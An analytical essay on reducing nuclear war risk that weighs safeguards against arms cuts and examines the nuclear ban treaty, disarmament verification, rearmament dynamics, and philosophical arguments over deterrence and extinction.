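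A more troubling objection is that leaders might take greater risks if they thought a nuclear war would stay small. Suppose a plan lowers the chance that first use leads to all-out war from 50 to 40 per cent. It would still reduce the expected harm from all-out war if it raised the chance of first use by less than a quarter. Founders Pledge answers that accidents happen whatever leaders believe, and that civil defence might discourage an attacker by making an attack's results less certain. The first answer is stronger because the benefit in an accidental war does not depend on guessing how an enemy thinks.

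Neglect is also a poor measure of value. A reader of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* commented that governments would spend heavily on these problems once a war began, so past budgets understate total spending. This is a fair point about feeding survivors over several years, but it is much less convincing for a war that could reach its worst stage within a day, which would leave no time to begin the research.

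### Objections from abolitionists and defenders of deterrence

Abolitionists fear that making arsenals safer also makes them acceptable. Some consider the weapons immoral even if nobody ever uses them, so a lower chance of war does not address their objection. Others argue that governments can promise dialogue and better hotlines in place of disarmament, and that public pressure for cuts then fades.

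Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that five nuclear powers declared in January 2022 that nuclear war must never be fought, but Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no date, venue or agenda. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the Shenzhen declaration but told Reuters, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

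But governments can pursue risk reduction and disarmament together. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up risk reduction centres in both capitals and signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. They later used the centres to send the messages that arms control treaties required. The abolitionists' criticism is stronger against vague declarations than against measures that also help governments verify cuts.

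Defenders of deterrence object that war becomes more attractive if it looks less dangerous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that limiting the likely harm of a nuclear war could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely. A similar problem arises for conventional wars in Trager's model. This is a serious argument against an unconditional no-first-use pledge by a state with a weak army. It gives little reason to oppose giving notice of launches or repairing a sensor, because neither makes an enemy more confident that it could attack safely.

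### How these measures compare with cuts

Rethink Priorities rated several goals by how much they would reduce nuclear risk and how hard they would be to achieve.

| Goal | Reduction in risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major | Moderately hard |
| Fewer strikes by mistake | Moderate | Moderately hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear states | Moderate | Moderately hard |
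| Partial disarmament | Moderate | Hard |
| Complete disarmament | Major | Almost impossible without radical change in the world |

*Tentative judgements by Rethink Priorities, mostly from before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.*

The researchers call their work rushed, so the ratings are only a rough guide, but they fit the political situation. A US president can change launch procedures without waiting for Russia or China, while deep cuts by all three countries would take years to negotiate. Better procedures also address a danger that cuts may not reduce, since a country with 100 vulnerable missiles ready to fire on warning could still start a war by mistake.

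Cuts limit the damage if every safeguard fails. A leader can cancel a pledge or restore a missile to alert within days, but cannot quickly replace thousands of dismantled warheads. Cuts also reduce the harm from a deliberate war, which better sensors would not prevent. If safeguards halved the chance of war and cuts halved the harm it would do, expected harm would fall to a quarter of its current level.

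## Banning nuclear weapons and keeping the number at zero

Abolishing nuclear weapons would go further than smaller arsenals and better safeguards, which would still leave some chance of a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament, and a newer treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban. If they all did, the remaining danger would depend on how soon other countries could discover cheating and on what governments would do in a crisis if each could rebuild its arsenal.

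### The duty to negotiate

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2021) notes that in 1996 the International Court of Justice read this as a duty to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate it. But the court's opinion was advisory, and it is hard to prove that a government is acting in bad faith if it keeps negotiating without result.

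Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), an important reason was that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

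Even an agreed document would have done little to shrink arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that negotiators cut or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to no-first-use and a successor to New START. InDepthNews (2026) reports that the American delegation ended by pointing out that the treaty is named after non-proliferation, not disarmament. Article VI, which covers disarmament, still binds members as much as the rest of the treaty does.

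### What the ban treaty requires

Other governments were frustrated with this record, so they wrote a ban without the nuclear states. In July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

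Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members may never develop, test, make, own or use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. They may not threaten to use them either, so the treaty also forbids nuclear deterrence. Nor may they encourage anyone else to do these things, which is hard to reconcile with asking an ally for nuclear protection.

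A nuclear-armed state could join the treaty in two ways. It could destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors confirm that its programme had ended. Or it could join while still armed, take its weapons out of service immediately, and submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them and closing or converting the factories. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons. A country that hosts another country's nuclear weapons, as Germany and Italy do, would have 90 days to get them removed.

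An international authority would negotiate the plan and check the work, but the treaty leaves its members to choose that authority and does not specify how inspectors would count warheads or find hidden ones. A member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. If it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the fighting ends.

The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are more than half of the world's countries. None of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

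### The first review conference

Members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty for the first time. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, while 46 countries outside the treaty came as observers. The members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urges all other countries to join the treaty.

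The main practical result is a UN-run programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that the members did not settle how to pay for this help in the long term. They postponed a planned trust fund, which FAS's *TPNW 3MSP overview and reflections* describes as a way to pay for health studies and then for aid based on their findings. They also adopted a plan to recruit more members and, according to Perera (2026) in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, made the treaty's scientific advisory group permanent.

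None of these decisions removes a warhead. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said the conference had influenced nuclear states. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation for test victims. The timing is consistent with her claim, but victims in both countries had been campaigning for decades.

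### The humanitarian case

Supporters of the ban first argue that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack on a city. IPPNW (2026), an international movement of doctors against nuclear war, told the conference that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals. The evidence that health services could not cope is very strong, but this argument matters less for a weapon fired at a ship or a remote base, which might injure few civilians.

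Supporters also argue that a nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. IPPNW says more than 95 per cent of people in Finland would lack adequate food within two years of a war that used a fraction of today's weapons. That figure depends on disputed estimates of how much soot the war would produce. If those estimates are much too high, far fewer people in neutral countries would die.

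Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African diplomat who presided over the conference, said the idea that states can keep nuclear weapons forever without anyone using them "defies credibility". He is right unless the yearly chance of nuclear war keeps falling fast enough to prevent eventual use from becoming almost certain.

Supporters add that using the weapons would be illegal, because the laws of war forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that nuclear attacks would generally break these laws. It could not decide whether this was also true when a state's survival was at stake, the case that matters most to defenders of deterrence.

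Supporters conclude from these claims that only eliminating the weapons can make people safe, which is the weakest step in their argument. Someone can accept that nuclear war would be terrible and could happen, and still think that a world at zero would be more dangerous because governments would fight more wars or race to rebuild. In 2023 the treaty's members set up a process, led by the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, to answer this objection. VCDNP's *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* explains that the process set the scientific evidence on harm against the theory of deterrence. The members fairly complain that deterrence puts them at risk without giving them a say, but that does not show that zero would be stable.

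### Whether stigma can work

The treaty's supporters do not expect nuclear states to sign soon. They hope the ban will first make the weapons shameful, so that banks stop lending to the companies that build them, allies refuse to host them and voters turn against them. The Loop's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty in a fracturing global landscape* describes the members as shaping a new norm without waiting for permission. There are signs of this inside nuclear states. Article 36's *Constructive engagement with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2018) reports that the Church of England's governing body passed a motion welcoming the treaty. The British government nevertheless raised its ceiling on warheads three years later.

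Campaigners took the idea from earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban adopted | 1997 | 2008 | 2017 |
| Members | About 160 | About 110 | 75 |
| Members that gave up stocks under the ban | Dozens | Dozens | None |
| United States, Russia and China | Outside | Outside | Outside |
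| Withdrawals | Five | One | None |

The earlier bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster bombs changed behaviour even among countries that did not join them. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the political climate.

But the stigma weakened when governments felt threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine both kinds of weapon. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

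Nuclear weapons are much harder to ban than landmines. Armies had other ways to do what mines did, and few governments thought their survival depended on mines. Dozens of countries that owned the weapons covered by earlier bans joined those bans and destroyed large stocks, whatever the great powers did. Stigma also affects governments unevenly, because churches, banks and voters have more influence on the British government than on North Korea's. Jens Stoltenberg, then head of NATO, said the world would not be safer if Russia, China and North Korea had nuclear weapons and NATO did not (Space War, *NATO UN anti nuke treaty at odds with existing non proliferation efforts*).

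Some supporters of the treaty are also disappointed. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) told members that the ban had strengthened norms against nuclear threats and testing but had not put enough pressure on nuclear states. It urged members to press for more immediate steps, such as a freeze on the size of nuclear forces and new talks between the United States and Russia.

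### The nuclear states' objections

In 2018 the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT declared, "We will not support, sign or ratify this Treaty" (quoted in TASS's *Russia, UK, China, US, France won't sign Treaty*). They also denied that the treaty could create law binding on countries outside it. They are probably right, since a state that consistently objects to a new rule of customary law is generally not bound by it.

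NATO said that the ban would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon and called the NPT the only credible path to disarmament, according to DW's *NATO dismisses new anti-nuclear UN treaty as risky* (2020). The ban has not eliminated any weapons so far. But nuclear states cannot easily recommend the NPT as the better path while removing commitments from its documents.

Opponents of the ban also fear that it will weaken the NPT by dividing its members. In 2020 the United States urged countries to withdraw their ratifications of the ban (Euronews, 2020). Supporters reply that the ban helps to carry out Article VI of the NPT and keeps the existing inspections of civilian nuclear industries. The supporters' argument is stronger, because disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran caused the last three NPT review conferences to fail, and the first of those failures came two years before the ban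 existed.

The objection about inspection is more serious. The ban requires most members only to keep their existing inspection agreements, or to accept a basic one that focuses on the nuclear material they declare. It requires more of a former nuclear state, which would have to give inspectors credible assurance that it had no undeclared material or activities. The European Student Think Tank's *Is nuclear disarmament still a dream* (2025) reports that Malaysia and New Zealand think inspectors could confirm disarmament without exposing military secrets. Supporters can also reasonably say that nobody could settle the details without the states that own the weapons. Even so, the UK government's *UNGA 73 First Committee UK statement* is right that the treaty leaves the technical problems unsolved.

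### Counting warheads and the material inside them

Inspectors would first need to know how many warheads exist. Past treaties limited missiles and bombers, which are large and easy to count, and no treaty has let inspectors watch a country dismantle its warheads. Estimates of Russia's stockpile differ by about 200 warheads. That gap hardly matters while Russia has thousands, but under a ban, an error of that size could hide what would today be one of the world's larger arsenals.

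Another check is to count plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials that every nuclear weapon needs. Inspectors would compare the amount a country had made with what they could find:

missing material = produced + imported − used − exported − still in stock

A small percentage error in a country's plutonium records could hide enough material for many weapons. In 2012 the US Department of Energy reported that it could not find about 2.4 tonnes of the plutonium in its records since 1944. Poor early measurements, and plutonium that stuck to pipes or went out with the waste, could explain the gap without any theft. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, so 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 400 like it. If the American government cannot account for its own plutonium more closely than that, foreign inspectors would struggle to do so in Russia or China.

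Physicists can check some of the records independently. In a reactor that uses graphite, the neutrons that make plutonium also change trace elements in the graphite, so a sample shows roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made. The method is accurate to within a few per cent at best, so it can expose a large lie but could still miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

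A government could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead. Inspectors would want to look inside, but the design is secret, and revealing it could help other countries build better weapons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to check a warhead without revealing its design in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead they know to be real and through the one they are checking, then compare how many come out at each point.

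To hide the design, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. Suppose 700 neutrons should reach one detector. The owner loads it with 300, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. All the other detectors also end at 1,000, so the inspectors learn only that the two objects match. If 850 neutrons reached the first detector instead, its total would be 1,150 and the inspectors would know something was wrong.

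The owner could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on which object. An owner who cheats then has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each test, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in ten tests.

Philippe and colleagues (2016) showed that the idea works on blocks of steel and aluminium, but nobody has used it to verify a real disarmament agreement. The method also requires one warhead that everyone accepts as real. Inspectors might get one from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country would take a great risk by putting fake warheads on its own missiles.

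### Finding hidden stocks

None of these methods would find a warhead that its owner had never declared. A few dozen would fit in an ordinary building, and the radiation from a shielded warhead is hard to detect from more than a few metres away. Inspectors would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies and on people who knew about the hidden warheads.

If k people know about a hidden stock, and each has a chance q of revealing it in any year, the chance that someone does so within t years is:

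1 − (1 − q)^(kt)

If 500 people knew the secret and each had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of revealing it, it would almost certainly come out within ten years. If only 50 knew, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. Building a new arsenal takes a large workforce, so it would be much harder to hide than a few old warheads in a bunker.

The formula assumes that people decide independently and that others believe them, and neither is certain. A police state could frighten everyone into silence. Informants can also lie, as some Iraqi exiles did about their country's weapons before the American invasion of 2003. If no country had nuclear weapons, a false report might push several countries into rearming.

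### South Africa's example

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs and had partly built a seventh, each designed to use about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme shut down as the Cold War wound down, Cuban troops left Angola and apartheid neared its end. Technicians took the bombs apart, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991.

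De Klerk did not publicly disclose South Africa's bombs until March 1993. By then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been checking the country's nuclear material for more than a year without any official account of the weapons. South Africa then let them visit former weapons sites, interview staff and go through the daily records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. They found no sign that it had kept a bomb or hidden any material.

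Inspectors were able to confirm South Africa's disarmament after the event, even though the country had already destroyed most of its design documents. But the case was unusually easy because the arsenal was tiny, one plant had made nearly all the material, no rival had nuclear weapons, and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Russia and the United States have each made tens of thousands of warheads at many sites over decades. South Africa kept its enriched uranium for civilian use, and about 220 kg reportedly remained decades later, enough for four more bombs of the old design.

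### Enforcing the rules

A ban would need a way to stop countries that cheat, as well as a way to detect them. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and all five now have nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first weapon three years after leaving the NPT, and repeated sanctions did not stop it from building dozens more.

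Enforcing a ban by force may destroy a factory but leave everyone knowing less about where the nuclear material is. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection, and by late 2026 the IAEA could no longer keep track of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran said the war had made inspections impossible.

Enforcement by conventional attack would also favour countries with the strongest conventional forces. Pakistan would have to trust that India would not use its larger army once both had disarmed, and Russia and China would worry about American missiles and aircraft. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine never fully controlled those weapons, but governments deciding whether to disarm will remember the invasion.

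### Would countries race to rearm?

Schelling made the best-known case against zero in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, arguing that it "would be a nervous world." He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans to rebuild nuclear weapons quickly and to destroy each other's factories before others could rebuild. In a serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started. The first to get a few weapons could threaten or attack the rest, so all would want to act early.

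Twenty-five years earlier, the American writer Jonathan Schell had seen the same ability to rebuild as a source of safety. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that countries give up their weapons but stay ready to make new ones within a fixed time, perhaps six weeks. A government tempted to cheat would know that its victims could soon rearm and retaliate. "Factory would deter factory", as he put it. Countries could spread out and protect the factories so that they could survive an attack.

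A simple calculation helps to compare these views. Suppose a cheat needs C days to build its first weapon, other countries notice after D days, and they then need R days to build theirs. The cheat is the only nuclear power for:

days of monopoly = D + R − C

If every country needs 90 days to build a weapon and the others notice the cheating after 30, the cheater's monopoly lasts 30 days. When building times are equal, the monopoly lasts as long as the cheating stays secret, however long building takes, so early detection matters more than fast production.

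A country that revealed hidden warheads would have a monopoly until others rebuilt theirs. Schell's short rebuilding time would shorten that monopoly, but it would also speed up the race that Schelling feared and leave diplomats less time to stop it, so no single rebuilding time solves both problems.

Schelling was probably right that crises would still be tense in a world without nuclear weapons. But they are tense now, and his essay has less about what abolition would prevent. Today a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch within minutes. If no country had nuclear weapons, a false alarm could lead one to start producing them, and inspectors might have weeks to discover the mistake. The danger would be much greater if countries planned to bomb each other's weapons factories at the first sign of rearmament, because a false report could then start a conventional war.

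### Conditions for abolition

In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, Perkovich and Acton (2008) complained that most work on disarmament dealt with cutting from thousands of warheads to hundreds and ignored the step from hundreds to zero. They asked what would have to be true before the nuclear-armed states could safely take that step.

To ban nuclear weapons, governments would first have to calm disputes that could lead to war, such as those over Taiwan and Kashmir, because no country will disarm if it expects to fight a nuclear-armed rival. They would also need inspections good enough to deter cheating, and a way to punish countries that cheat even if a great power objects.

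Perkovich and Acton also stressed the risk from civilian nuclear power. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so a world without nuclear weapons would need much tighter control of such plants, perhaps including international ownership. Governments would also have to agree on what to do with weapons scientists and how much ability to rebuild weapons each country could keep.

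They advised working towards zero despite these difficulties, because many of the steps would be useful even if countries never got there, and some problems may look easier once arsenals are small. That is sensible advice, but most of their conditions are further from being met than they were in 2008. The United States and Russia have no treaty limiting their arsenals, China refuses three-way cuts, and India and Pakistan fought in 2025.

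### What would remain at zero

No treaty can make people forget how to build a bomb. The basic physics is in textbooks, and many countries have reactors, uranium and trained engineers. The time a country would need to rearm depends on what it kept:

| What the country keeps | Rough time to a first weapon |
|---|---|
| Finished parts, including fissile cores | Days to weeks |
| Fissile material but no parts | Months |
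| Civilian enrichment plants | About a year |
| Knowledge and general industry only | Several years |

*Orders of magnitude for a technically advanced country.*

The practical skill needed to build nuclear weapons fades without use. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designers learn much of their craft from experience and from each other, so a long enough break could partly "uninvent" the bomb. When the United States needed more of a secret material used in some of its warheads, it took years to recover the process because it had kept few records and few of the people who knew how to make the material were left. Simple designs are easier to recover, though. South Africa built its bombs with a fairly small team, and the designers of the Hiroshima bomb were confident enough in it that it was used without a full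 test.

The remaining risk is the chance that some country rearms multiplied by the chance that this leads to nuclear use. For example, using invented figures, if a country rearmed in 1 per cent of years and a tenth of those cases led to nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use would be 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. The first war would probably involve a handful of weapons, far too few to burn hundreds of cities.

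That protection would last only as long as arsenals stayed small. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. If rearmament set off an arms race that nobody stopped, arsenals could return to today's size within a decade or two.

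## Weighing rare catastrophe against more frequent lesser wars

A world without nuclear weapons might have more wars between great powers, while a world that keeps them has a small chance each year of a much deadlier one. Which world would have fewer deaths depends largely on how many conventional wars deterrence prevents, and nobody knows that number. Some philosophers think the choice should not depend on the number of deaths.

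### The break-even point

Keeping nuclear weapons costs fewer lives than abolishing them if:

a × C + z × M > p × N

Here, a is the number of extra conventional great-power wars there would be each year if nobody had nuclear weapons, and C is the number of deaths in each. z is the yearly chance that countries would rearm after abolition and fight a nuclear war, and M is the number of deaths in that war. On the right, p is the yearly chance of nuclear war if states keep their weapons, and N is the number of deaths it would cause.

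Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, a conventional great-power war would kill 100 million, and nobody would rearm. To save lives on balance, deterrence then has to prevent more than 20 conventional wars for each nuclear war it risks. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, deterrence has to prevent more than two conventional wars a century.

| Change to the example | Conventional wars that deterrence must prevent per century |
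|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Chance of nuclear war is 1% a year | 20 |
| Chance of nuclear war is 0.05% a year | 1 |
| Nuclear war kills 5 billion | 5 |
| Nuclear war kills 360 million, with no famine | 0.4 |
| Conventional war kills 20 million | 10 |
| Abolition leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million | Just under 2 |
| Abolition leaves a 0.05% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion | 1 |

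*Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.*

The chance of nuclear war affects the result most, because published estimates of it differ about 40-fold, while estimates of the deaths differ about 15-fold. Rearmament hardly matters if it leads to a war with a handful of weapons, but it matters a great deal if it leads back to large arsenals. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, expects that the survivors of a small nuclear war would probably rebuild large arsenals.

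Two world wars began in the first half of the twentieth century, a rate of four a century. If deterrence prevents wars at that rate, and each would kill 100 million people, it saves as many lives as nuclear war would be expected to take if the chance of such a war is 0.2 per cent a year. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median estimate of that chance was 0.24 per cent among specialists and 0.05 per cent among superforecasters. On these assumptions, deterrence would save lives on balance at the superforecasters' estimate but not at the specialists'.

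This comparison favors deterrence in one way, because neither world war killed 100 million people and there is no proof that nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war. But it also works against deterrence, because the survey counted any nuclear war with more than 10 million deaths, and many such wars would kill far fewer than 2 billion people.

### Lackey's sum and Kavka's rule

The American philosopher Douglas Lackey used expected deaths to argue for unilateral disarmament in 1982. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises the argument, which compares the most likely nuclear war under deterrence with the most likely nuclear attack on a United States that had disarmed alone. Lackey estimated that the war, with both sides firing, would kill at least 15 times as many people as the one-sided attack. Deterrence would then save lives only if an attack on a disarmed America were more than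 15 times as likely as nuclear war under deterrence, and Lackey did not believe that it was. For example, if deterrence carried a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of war, disarmament would cause more expected deaths only if the chance of an attack rose above 3 per cent a year.

One advantage of this argument is that it requires only the ratio of the two chances. History gives mixed evidence about that ratio. The only nuclear attacks were on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Since then, nuclear states have fought long wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine against opponents without nuclear weapons, and have not used their own.

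Gregory Kavka, another American philosopher, thought that nobody had reliable enough numbers for this kind of calculation. Kavka and Russell Hardin both published criticisms of Lackey's article in 1983, and Lackey (1983) replied in *Disarmament Revisited*. Kavka had already proposed a different rule in 1980, for people who cannot measure two possible disasters but can rank them by how bad and how likely they are. Kavka argued that it is rational for them to choose the policy with the best chance of avoiding both.

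Kavka considered two disasters, nuclear war and Soviet domination of the world. He thought domination after American disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so the rule favoured keeping the weapons, even though keeping them made nuclear war, the worse disaster, more likely.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, found a gap in this reasoning. Each policy carries some risk of both disasters, so a ranking may not reveal which policy has the lower total. Some invented figures make the problem clear:

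| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Disarmament, if domination is fairly likely | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| Disarmament, if domination is very likely | 1% | 10% | 11% |

The four risks rank in the same order under both sets of figures for disarmament: domination after disarmament, war under deterrence, domination under deterrence, and war after disarmament. But Kavka's rule favours disarmament under the first set and deterrence under the second.

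McMahan preferred to make the worse disaster less likely, unless doing so made the lesser one more likely by a significantly larger amount or had other effects bad enough to outweigh the gain. This also requires a rough idea of the probabilities, so Kavka's doubts apply here too. Their positions were closer than they seem, since Kavka accepted that his rule loses its force if nuclear war is likely under deterrence, and McMahan accepted that Kavka's rule might be reasonable if disarmament made domination nearly certain.

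More seriously, Kavka's rule ignores how much worse one disaster is than another. Following it would mean accepting a 5 per cent chance of losing 2 billion people to avoid a 6 per cent chance of losing 100 million. When the death tolls differ that much, even rough numbers are better than a ranking.

Martin Hellman, an American engineer who applies power-station safety methods to deterrence, argues that estimates can be useful even if they are wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. That is true when the estimated chance of nuclear war is far from the break-even point of 0.2 per cent a year. If the estimate were 1 in 100 million a year, an error that large would not change the conclusion. But the published estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, and a tenfold error there can reverse the conclusion.

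Katzenstein (2025) is more sceptical, and thinks in *The Missiles of 1962* that scholars of nuclear strategy too often treat deep uncertainty as a risk they can measure. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption of a 0.35 per cent yearly chance of a large nuclear war, and supposes such a war would kill a billion people. Those figures imply 3.5 million expected deaths a year, though Katzenstein gives 5 million. To offset 3.5 million deaths a year, deterrence would have to prevent a war that would kill 100 million people about every 29 years.

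### The war that kills everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a count of deaths leaves out most of what a nuclear war could destroy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

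The last 1 per cent of today's population would be about 80 million people. Their deaths would also end human history, which might have barely started. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Parfit pointed out that people with very different values could accept this view. Some would regret the happiness that nobody would live to feel, and others the lost progress in science, art and justice.

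Those future lives can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Rendall cites an estimate by Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that about a quadrillion people (a million billion) will have lived if humanity lasts another 10 million years. Suppose a nuclear war that kills 2 billion also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the top of Oman's range for a very large war. The expected loss then includes 100 billion future lives, and deterrence has to prevent 1,020 conventional wars for each nuclear war instead of 20. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000, it has to prevent 120.

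However, a conventional war could also endanger the future, for instance by starting a race to rearm. If each such war had a 1 in 200,000 chance of leading to extinction, the break-even point would return to 20, so the answer depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities.

Counting future people changes the comparison much less if humanity survives. CEARCH, the charity-research group that estimated the value of arsenal limits, calculates that preventing one death leads to about 6.4 more lives through the person's descendants. The same multiplier applies to deaths in a conventional war, so the ratio stays at 20.

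Rendall argues that deterrence is unfair to later generations even if some people would survive a nuclear war. Each generation enjoys a lower risk of war and passes the danger on, until a large war leaves everyone born afterwards worse off. People who did not know when they would be born would not agree to this. Rendall asks whether Crusaders armed with nuclear weapons would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian.

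The argument assumes that a catastrophic war is almost certain in the long run. But the danger can fall, as The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* suggests it did after the Cuban missile crisis. If it keeps falling, later generations may share the benefits of deterrence as well as the costs.

### Objections to letting extinction dominate

Some people argue that extinction would harm only those it killed, because people who never exist lose nothing. McMahan starts his reply with a view most people share, that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, because that would be bad for the person. If so, creating someone with a good life must benefit that person, and there is some moral reason to do it.

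The reply is persuasive but leaves open how much future lives should count. On its own, it implies that failing to settle a second planet would be as bad as extinction if both prevented the same number of lives. McMahan therefore adds that extinction would end human culture and make the last generation's lives much less meaningful. McMahan also denies that enough barely good lives can always outweigh fewer very good ones. Anyone who agrees has a reason not to simply multiply a quadrillion lives by a probability.

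Other objections are about the probabilities. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Rendall quotes, argued that an infinite loss is still infinite however unlikely it is. But this reasoning also applies to abolition, which leaves some chance of a war that ends humanity. Both policies would then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing those losses could not help anyone choose. Treating the loss as huge but finite avoids that problem, but estimates of the danger vary so widely that different estimates could support opposite policies.

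*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* warns that focusing on extinction could do harm. If experts call a war that kills millions "small", they might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, though the essay admits it cannot estimate how large this effect would be. The essay also argues that money spent on the worst case can't be spent on preventing the first explosion. This point is weaker than it looks, because preventing the first explosion also prevents the wars that could grow from it.

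### Whether the threat itself is wrong

Many critics of deterrence would reject it even if it saved lives on average. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny argues that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would have neither a moral nor a selfish reason to destroy the attacker's population. Retaliation would kill innocent people and bring nobody back. Many critics add that if an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend it, even if only in response to an attack.

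This objection is strongest against threats to cities. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, notes that a limited strike on a remote military base might not be aimed at civilians and might do no more harm than its purpose justified. But a threat to attack every military target, including those near towns, would still be a threat to kill many civilians.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, questioned whether it is always wrong to intend a wrongful act. In his example, a country can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The intention will very probably deter the attack, and retaliation would do no more harm than the attack itself. Kavka concluded that the country would be right to form the intention, even though it would be wrong to retaliate if the attack came anyway.

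Kavka argued that the usual principle overlooks how deterrent intentions differ from most others. Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, which is why the principle seems obvious. A deterrent intention itself affects the opponent, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

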